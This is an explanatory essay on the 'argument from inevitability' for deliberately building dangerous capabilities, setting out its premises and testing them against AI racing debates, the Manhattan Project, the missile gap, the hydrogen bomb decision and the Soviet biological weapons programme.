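# Should a dangerous capability be built deliberately because it will emerge anyway?

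## The argument and the premises it needs

Proponents of the argument from inevitability hold that a dangerous capability will emerge anyway, from nature, from other people or from technology's own development, so careful people should deliberately build it early, while there is still time to study it and prepare. Physicists reasoned this way about the atomic bomb, virologists about experiments that make bird flu spread between mammals, and AI companies now reason this way about their own products. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic calls this a calculated bet.

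A forecast recommends nothing by itself. A seismologist who expects an earthquake has no reason to set one off. Getting from "it is coming" to "we should build it" takes six premises:

1. If we abstain, the capability will still come from another source, and soon (*arrival*).
2. Our building it does not cause or hasten its arrival elsewhere (*independence*).
3. What we build resembles what would have come, so lessons and defences carry over (*likeness*).
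4. People in fact use the time or knowledge gained to reduce the harm (*protective use*).
5. Nobody could get the same protection without building the capability (*no safer route*).
6. Accidents, theft and misuse of what we build cost less than the protection gained (*containment*).
7. Therefore we should build it, deliberately and early.

In its sentence, Anthropic states only the premise that the capability will emerge anyway, so readers must supply the other five. All six premises are about consequences, so the argument differs from the moral claim that a harmful act is excusable when somebody else would have done it.

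### What each premise contributes

The arrival premise covers both how likely the capability is to emerge anyway and when. If it is false, the builder has created a danger that nobody would otherwise have faced, or has brought one forward by decades. The best general support for arrival is the number of people who could act. When one actor is enough to bring something about and each relies on its own judgement, somebody will probably misjudge and go ahead, even if nearly everyone sees that abstaining is wiser. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that the chance of somebody acting approaches one as the number of actors grows. With twenty actors, each with an independent 5% chance of going ahead, it is 64%. AI has many potential actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72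 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the curse assumes that the actors cannot coordinate or share information, and they often can.

Independence is the premise that the builder's work does not raise anyone else's chances of building the capability. If it is false, the builder helps to cause the arrival that was supposed to justify building. Even a warning can raise others' chances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but they will not listen unless he gives a reason, and giving one would spread the secret. A finished product leaks more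 easily than an idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI developers who fall behind can steal a leader's model or use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of the stronger one.

Researchers can expect to learn something useful from a deliberately built capability only if it resembles the one that would emerge anyway. If it doesn't, defenders prepare for the wrong threat and may feel safer than they are. AI safety researchers often worry that results from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and some conclude that they must work with the strongest systems available. But the more closely a laboratory's version resembles the real danger, the more damage it does if it escapes, even though researchers also learn more from it.

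Preparation time is the interval between careful actors having a capability and others having it without safeguards. The argument needs someone to use that time to develop protections, a premise that is easy to take for granted. If nobody does, building the capability early only adds a risk of accidents. Competition makes this failure more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a race would shorten the time for making advanced AI safe and draw money and people away from safety research. A builder who cites rivals as the reason for building may therefore be badly placed to use the preparation time.

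Another argument for building is that it gets preparation started. Bostrom borrowed it from the engineer Eric Drexler, and Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, sets out its steps. The risks of some technology are great, and reducing them will take a long period of serious preparation. Society will prepare only once it takes the technology seriously, which will happen only once a large effort to build it is underway. An effort that starts early also takes longer to succeed, because it starts from more primitive tools. So the effort should start at once, to allow the most time for preparation. None of these steps establishes that the technology would arrive if nobody launched the effort. If it would not, the effort creates the risk along with the preparation. Bostrom offered the argument as an example of political second-guessing, and both he and Häggström had qualms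 about that way of arguing.

The premise that there is no safer route requires comparing building with the best protection available without it, which may be a good deal better than doing nothing. For example, a powerful enough quantum computer would break nearly all current encryption, and Sandberg describes how the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put quantum-safe encryption in place before one exists. They can do this because they already know from theory what such a machine could do. Protection without building may be harder to achieve for AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why research on alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend) might depend on frontier systems: researchers need powerful systems to study, and powerful systems could do some of the research themselves.

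A failure of containment can defeat the argument even when the other five premises hold, because a bad enough accident does more harm than the protection would have prevented. If the capability is stolen, the thief can misuse it, and the independence premise also fails because the capability has reached someone else through the builder's work. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. They doubted that any company could reach level four or five within a few months.

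### Nature, other people and technology itself

Proponents differ over who or what would produce the capability if they abstained, and the weak point shifts with the answer.

Virologists who do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, can argue that a virus may acquire the same properties in nature by mutation. Independence is easy to defend here, since viruses in wild birds mutate at the same rate whatever a laboratory does, unless the laboratory's strain escapes. Likeness is usually the weakest premise, because evolution can take an enormous number of routes. An observer of the first living cells might have predicted that complex organisms would follow, but would hardly have predicted birds. A laboratory that produces one dangerous combination of mutations has shown that the combination is possible, but not that it is the one to prepare for.

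When the capability would otherwise come from other people, independence is usually the weakest premise, because rivals watch, copy and respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless. They think that condition is unrealistic. Racing can persuade an opponent that it has to race too, which makes the prediction that it would race come true.

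*What if we just…didn't build AGI* (Sharpe, 2025) argued that building AGI is a choice and that people could decide against it. The replies include a short dispute about how much a slowdown by the leading country would also slow others. Carl Shulman objected that if the United States slowed down alone, the international gap would narrow, leaving less room for safety work and less ability to pause when a pause would matter. A commenter called Larks answered that a country that copies the leader's models and smuggles its chips would slow down too. Shulman granted some truth to this, but still expected the gap to narrow on balance, and expected most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less. Neither quantified the effect. They disagreed about how independent other countries' progress is from the leader's, which in practice is nearly always a matter of degree.

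The third version holds that the capability will emerge from the general advance of technology, whoever is working on it, and names no rival. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, is an example. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, criticize the book for turning technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". Similar language appeared in the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

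The arrival premise is usually the weakest in this version, mainly because the date is uncertain. A long-run trend can make a capability look certain without showing whether it will come in five years or in 150. The independence premise is also shaky. Technology advances because people decide to fund and build particular things, and a company that forecasts a trend and then spends billions to stay ahead of it is part of that trend. Fisher and Severini add that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to get there first.

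### Why "eventually" does not give "soon"

The most careful statement of technological inevitability is the technological completion conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture holds that, unless people more or less give up research and development, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box that represents the possible capabilities. The way the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but enough sand fills the whole box. The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could develop, even though research in general continues. Bostrom also notes that obtaining a capability does not mean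 anybody will use it.

Even if the conjecture is true, we can't infer from it when a capability will arrive. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg remarks that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough, so for some 170 years the obstacle was probably something other than engineering. A capability with a constant 1% chance of arriving each year is more than 99% likely to arrive within five centuries, but only 26% likely to arrive within thirty years. Someone who builds it now because it is "inevitable" has most likely made it arrive several decades earlier.

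The conjecture also gives the argument from inevitability only limited support. It concerns which capabilities humanity eventually obtains, and it explicitly allows that research funding can bring some of them sooner. Proponents of building early want to change when a capability arrives and who has it first, so they already accept that people can influence timing. That influence can often be used to delay a capability as well.

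### Changing the order of arrival

Differential technology development is the idea that people can and should change the order in which technologies arrive to reduce risk. Sandberg states the principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." This means slowing work that raises risk and speeding up work that lowers it. The protective work can modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do to guard nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. It can also limit the technology's damage from outside, as seat belts do, or replace the technology with something less harmful, as clean energy can replace fossil fuels. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the idea could guide research funding, regulation and philanthropy, particularly in synthetic biology and AI.

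Bostrom observes that even if people are bound to develop every possible technology, it still matters whether protection comes before the danger, how long any gap lasts, and what society is like when the danger arrives. If societies are slowly getting better at handling dangerous inventions, that is a reason to delay the riskiest ones, or at least to avoid speeding them up.

Yet differential technological development does not always count against building a dangerous capability. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the 2002 passage in which Bostrom introduced the idea, which includes an argument from inevitability. Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early because its risks were "dangers that we will have to face at some point no matter what", and because it could help against other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen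 objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and doubts that many people today would class work on it as protective. Older technologies can be hard to classify too. A seemingly defensive shield against nuclear missiles may make a country feel safe enough to strike first.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. Suppose the capability would cause 100 units of harm if it arrived without protections, building it first would let us develop protections that prevent 60 of those units, and building it would add 10 units of expected harm from accidents. If the capability arrives elsewhere after we have built it, the total expected harm is 40 + 10 = 50 units.

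| Assumption about arrival | Cost of abstaining | Cost of building |
|---|---|---|
| Certain whatever we do | 100 | 50 |
| 30% likely if we abstain, certain if we build | 30 | 50 |
| 30% likely whatever we do | 30 | 22 |

The figure of 22 is 30% of 40, plus 10 for accidents. More generally, let *p* be the probability of arrival if we abstain and *q* the probability if we build. The expected loss is then 100*p* if we abstain and 40*q* + 10 if we build.

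If building makes arrival certain, *q* is 1 and building has an expected loss of 50, whatever *p* is. Abstaining has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the two choices are equal when *p* is 50%, and abstaining is better below that. If building leaves the probability unchanged, they are equal when 100*p* = 40*p* + 10, or when *p* is about 17%. Two people who agree that *p* is 30% can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether building changes the probability of arrival. At that *p*, building has the lower expected loss only if *q* is below 50%.

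The remaining premises change the other numbers. If likeness or protective use half fails, the work removes 30 units of harm instead of 60. Where building makes arrival certain, the expected harm from building is then 80 units, and the break-even probability rises from 50% to 80%. If containment fails badly enough for the expected harm from accidents to reach 60 units, building has no advantage even when arrival is certain. A safer route would reduce the expected harm from abstaining. If work that involves no building could remove 45 of the 100 units, abstaining would have an expected harm of 55*p*, and the break-even probability would be 91% where building makes arrival certain. Once the safer work removes 50 units or more, building does not have the lower expected harm at any probability of arrival.

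## The atomic bomb, the missile gap and the hydrogen bomb

Three times between 1939 and 1961, Americans expected a totalitarian rival to get ahead of them in a decisive weapon, and each time the United States hurried to build it. They were wrong about Germany's atomic bomb and the size of the Soviet missile force. The Soviet Union did build a hydrogen bomb, as they had expected, but partly because of American work.

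### The race with Germany

In 1933 Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's thought experiment, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. He kept this dangerous idea secret for six years. After scientists in Germany split the uranium atom, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 to urge American work on uranium. They had little evidence about German plans except that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that physicists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. But German scientists had made the key discovery, so it was reasonable to fear that they were ahead.

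Roosevelt approved a serious programme only in October 1941. By then, British physicists had calculated that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb, and that producing it would take two or three years. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay on mistaken arms races, reports that spending on the American programme, the Manhattan Project, peaked at 0.4% of US GDP.

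Somebody was likely to build the bomb eventually. Physicists in several countries were following the same line of research before the war, according to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). During the war, the United States and Britain chose to build a bomb, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany chose not to go ahead.

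Germany decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources a bomb would need, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Belfield gives three reasons for the decision. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the materials and workers. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Historians still argue over whether Heisenberg held back on purpose or misunderstood the physics. Holloway also describes a middle position, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and never tried to work out what one would require. About 1,000 people worked on the German project in all, compared with more than 600,000 on the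 Soviet project by 1951.

The Allies took more than two years to find out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos to Europe to learn how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its members read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came with the British team to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Earlier, when he first saw what fission might do, he had tried to put it out of his mind. He later recalled that he feared someone would build a bomb, and that "the thought that I would do it did not occur", according to The Independent.

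*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Joseph Rotblat's 1985 essay on leaving the project, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally that was losing thousands of people a day in the fight against Germany. He was also beginning to doubt that the Germans were close to building a bomb, because the Americans were taking so long. He says in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut.

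Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Belfield, following the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, says that no other scientist resigned over the news about Germany.

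Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. Rotblat learned their reasons for staying from conversations before and after he left. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all these scientists together were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

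Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. They wrote that they had built it as a defence against Germany. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

The scientists took the arrival premise to mean that Hitler would soon have a bomb even if they did not build one. That stopped being true in June 1942. They could not have foreseen this in 1939 or even in 1941, and if they had wrongly assumed that Germany would fail, the Nazis would have had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Even a modest chance of that was a strong reason to start, but it was no reason to continue after November 1944, when the Americans had evidence that the premise was false. By then, the people who wanted to continue had found other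 purposes for the bomb, so the failure of the original argument changed almost nothing.

The independence premise also failed for another rival, the Soviet Union. The British physicists' report reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. Stalin authorised a small research project in September 1942. As late as May 1945, its leaders were asking for only another 400 people for the main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. In August 1949, Soviet scientists tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb, working from a description by Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for them. Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the stolen information, but more slowly.

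Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the cost. If the bomb had come after Stalin's death in March 1953, the chances of international control might have been much better. A decade is probably an overestimate, because Britain had decided in 1941 to build a bomb. But even a delay of a few years would have meant that the first bomb arrived in Stalin's last years.

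### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a panel of government advisers warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind, and the supposed shortfall became known as the missile gap. Planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate. The United States responded by building up its own missiles as fast as it could.

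The CIA analyst Howard Stoertz reviewed the forecasts in a paper in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961), also records what each service had expected the year before.

| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, December 1957 | 500 missiles, possibly by mid-1960 |
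| Joint intelligence estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 on launchers |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 on launchers |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 on launchers |

In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, since published by the State Department). The Air Force rejected that figure and went on believing that they had about 50. Even the estimate of 10 to 25 was too high, and the CIA later lowered it. Ellsberg recalled the true figure as four missiles at a single site, against about forty American ones. Belfield dates the discovery that the Soviets had so few to June 1961, but the agencies' June estimate was the older one that the September estimate replaced.

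The analysts knew a good deal about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but very little about production or deployment. In a draft briefing of February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent called the evidence "fragmentary and equivocal" and admitted that he and his colleagues would rather not have given numbers. They included numbers because they thought the threat too serious to leave out. They based these on what Soviet factories could produce and how much they thought Soviet leaders would value the missiles. They found no firm evidence of missile sites but, according to Stoertz, concluded that this did not mean there were none.

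That was a fair point about a country they could barely photograph, but it meant that nothing they were likely to observe could lower the forecast. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with eventually settling the question. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. Meanwhile Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

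So the premise that the capability would arrive anyway was wrong about quantity and timing. The Soviet Union had the technology and threatened Western Europe with an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, but it did not have the large intercontinental force that was supposed to make a rapid American buildup urgent. Officials had some reason to doubt the forecast before 1961, because the Army and Navy, with access to the same evidence, had expected a third as many missiles as the CIA. Better photography could resolve the disagreement without anyone building anything dangerous.

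The discovery did not slow the American build-up. The Soviet build-up came later. Holloway says that after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Soviet leaders decided to match the United States in numbers, more for status than to cover military targets, because they thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals. US analysts put the Soviet ICBM force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964 and expected 250 to 350 a year later, according to State Department records. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about 40,000 of the world's 70,000 nuclear weapons.

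It is uncertain how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to American missiles. In September 1961 US analysts still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers within a few years, and they forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963. If they were right, much of the early growth would have happened anyway. But the same analysts had just misjudged Soviet plans by a factor of ten. Holloway's account suggests that the American lead mattered most to the build-up's eventual size, because the Soviet Union wanted to match whatever the United States had built.

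### Were they really in a race?

Belfield treats the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up as the same mistake. In both cases, good and clever people became convinced they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had in fact decided not to race. The main effect was that dangerous weapons arrived earlier, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and around five years for ICBMs. Belfield was writing for people who work on AI risk, and worried that they might one day call for an American sprint to AGI out of fear of a Chinese project that did not exist.

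Belfield's first lesson is to make sure a race is on before joining it. The second is to be wary of secrecy. Security officials silenced Rotblat, and the government classified the 1961 missile figures above Top Secret, so the people best placed to correct each mistake could not openly do so. The third is that scientists have more power than they think, because neither sprint could have gone ahead without them.

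One of several objections from readers was that two hand-picked cases cannot show that people generally overestimate their rivals, and that Belfield had mentioned cases of the opposite error without letting them affect the lessons. Belfield accepted this, and replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about how common such mistakes are. The essay does give further examples that support its case. One is the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when US analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the Soviets had about 30 of the main type. Another is Soviet biological weapons, which Moscow built partly because it wrongly expected the Americans to cheat on a treaty.

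American officials, on the other hand, believed the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, recalls that in 1945 most American atomic scientists predicted four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. It astonished officials, who had forgotten the scientists' prediction or never heard it.

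Another reader saw hindsight bias in the essay, arguing that people under deep uncertainty have to weigh the possible outcomes, and that one of those was a nuclear-armed Hitler. Belfield largely agreed, having already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". A related objection was that the race with Germany may have been real until 1942, in which case the lesson is to keep checking whether the race is still on. Belfield answered that serious American funding began only in late 1941, so the early years were hardly a sprint. That does not settle the objection, because both countries were exploring a bomb in those years and either might have decided to build one.

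The more damaging criticism of the Manhattan Project is that it carried on, and Belfield and the critics mostly agree on this. One reader noted that people who have invested heavily in a project are less likely to abandon it when the evidence changes. Belfield added that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. A government that builds because a rival is building should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make it stop and who will look for it.

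### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, set off a secret argument in Washington about how to respond. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, in which light atoms join together. Adding fuel makes the explosion larger, with no upper limit.

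The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chairman. All eight members present opposed the programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They objected because the bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, which made it useful mainly against cities, and six warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They were also unsure whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs.

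These six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, without assuming that the Soviets would do the same. They argued that if the Soviets built one, an American programme "will not prove a deterrent to them", and that if the Soviets used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspections. The committee still recommended more fission bombs, battlefield nuclear weapons and research on using a little fusion to boost a fission explosion.

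Supporters of the Super replied that Soviet success was only a matter of time, so renouncing the weapon would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. Oppenheimer came to support the bomb after 1951, when a new idea of Teller's showed that it would work. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, he changed his mind largely because he thought a Soviet bomb was inevitable.

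| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", partly fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, easily adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb design | 1.6 megatons |

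### Would the Soviets have held back too?

Soviet physicists began studying the hydrogen bomb in 1945, partly because of intelligence about American work. In 1948 Fuchs handed over detailed American plans, and within three months the Soviet government had ordered its own research. Andrei Sakharov, then a young theorist, came up with the Layer Cake design later that year. In June 1949, before Truman had made any decision about the bomb, a conference of the leading Soviet weapons scientists recommended how to proceed.

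Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear programme, did not act on the conference's advice. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), a history based on Soviet records, reports that Beria made no new administrative decisions until 31 January 1950, the day of Truman's announcement. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996), within four days of the announcement Beria's committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and on 26 February the government ordered the construction of a bomb. Beria told Stalin that the Soviet Union needed this weapon because the enemy was going to have it.

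Part of the delay occurred because Beria was preoccupied with the first atomic test until August 1949. Over the next five months, the weapons laboratory did little more than order the recruitment of extra theorists. Truman's announcement probably turned a research effort into a construction programme.

American tests then helped the Soviet program. York thought the Soviets might have learned something about the design from Mike's radioactive fallout, but later evidence counts against this. According to Holloway, they did not know how powerful Mike had been and were not even sure it was a fusion device. They learned more from Bravo. By early 1954 Soviet physicists had given up on one of their two designs and were finding that the other, the Layer Cake, could not be made much larger. Goncharov writes that Bravo convinced them that an effective method existed and that it could be neither of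 these. Within two months they had found that method, which was to use radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion charge. They had not copied the American design, but knowing that a solution existed helped them direct their search.

Sakharov doubted that American restraint would have achieved anything. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them. They would have taken an American renunciation for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov later became a dissident and a Nobel peace laureate, and had no reason to flatter Stalin. But in 1949 he was 28 and had no part in top-level decisions, so his account of what they would have done is an informed judgement. The Soviet records support his view that the programme would have continued, but give less support to the idea that it would have moved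 at the same speed.

York asked what would have happened if the Americans had held back and the Soviets had not. In what he called the worst plausible case, the Soviets still test a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. But their August 1953 test, which used some fusion, would already have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme. With better computers and more experimental data than in 1950, the Americans would have had their own bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would not have mattered, because it takes years to get from a test to a deployed force. York thought it more probable that, without the American Mike test to spur them, the Soviets would not have succeeded until 1957 or 1958. He thought the chance that restraint would have prevented the weapon altogether was much less than even, but he considered the risk of holding back small enough to be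 worth taking.

York may have overstated how quickly the Americans would have caught up. On the other hand, he assumed the Soviets would have reached their 1953 test on schedule without Truman's announcement, and records published since then make that doubtful.

In the hydrogen bomb decision, the premise that the weapon would arrive anyway was probably sound, but the premise of independence was not. The premise that there was no safer route was also weak. The committee had explained in October 1949 why existing atomic bombs would deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and later events gave no reason to think it was wrong. The United States also did not use its three-year lead to reduce the danger. Holloway estimates that the total explosive power of the US stockpile grew from about 70 megatons in 1953 to thousands of megatons four years later.

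Nobody in Washington could have known that Beria had not acted on his scientists' recommendations. But Fermi and Rabi had proposed a way to learn something about Soviet intentions, which was to offer the pledge and watch for a test. Detecting a test was realistic, since American scientists had just detected the Soviet atomic test from its fallout. Truman announced the programme without making the offer.

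## Biological weapons, mirror life and other technologies left unbuilt

Nearly twenty years after Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, President Richard Nixon gave up the United States' biological weapons and asked for nothing in return.

### The American renunciation of 1969

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing biological weapons. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the programme had only just reached fruition when Nixon ended it on 25 November.

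In the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said the United States would renounce biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as immunisation. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He also promised that renouncing them would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who showed no such restraint, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. The military destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972.

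Britain, which had also given up its programme, had proposed a treaty to ban these weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

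At the end of 1971, while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a secret expansion of a weapons programme begun in 1928. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, many under civilian cover, and about 65,000 staff, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Several factories were kept ready for a major war, and together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

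Historians still do not know why Soviet leaders did this, because the documents remain secret. Zilinskas (2016) gives part of the answer in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and scientists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering appealed to the military for support. Some of the demand for the weapons therefore came from scientists who wanted research funding.

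### Was it right to abstain when the rival did not?

The premise that the capability would emerge anyway was true in this case. The Soviet Union built biological weapons after the United States had stopped, and on a larger scale. Nixon was probably still right to end the American program, because the argument for building the weapons failed on other premises.

The Soviet biological weapons programme drew on American work. After 1945 the Soviets learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, and they later copied technical details that the US military had carelessly published. One Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a precedent in American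 work before 1969. If the Americans had continued into the era of genetic engineering, the Soviets would probably have learned from that work too.

The Soviet Union may have reacted to an American programme that did not exist. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to pass on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

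Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg testified that, judging from interviews with former officials and scientists, it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the deception could have influenced how much anthrax the Soviets made but not their decision to cheat.

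The premise that there was no safer route was weaker still. American germ weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones. Vaccines and treatments might have, and Nixon continued research on them. The United States could threaten retaliation with its nuclear weapons instead.

A better argument for continuing is that people who stop working on a weapon may fail to see what an enemy is doing with it. Nixon's promise about intelligence turned out badly. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The programme's full scale emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. But an American weapons factory would not have revealed the Soviet ones. American researchers had already tried to produce antibiotic-resistant strains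 before 1969, so defenders had some idea of what to prepare for. Inspections, which the two governments had dropped from the treaty, would have been more useful than either the factory or the research.

Containment was a problem too. In 1937 the deputy director of a Soviet military institute unknowingly caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow to report on his work. He infected two other people there, and all three died. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

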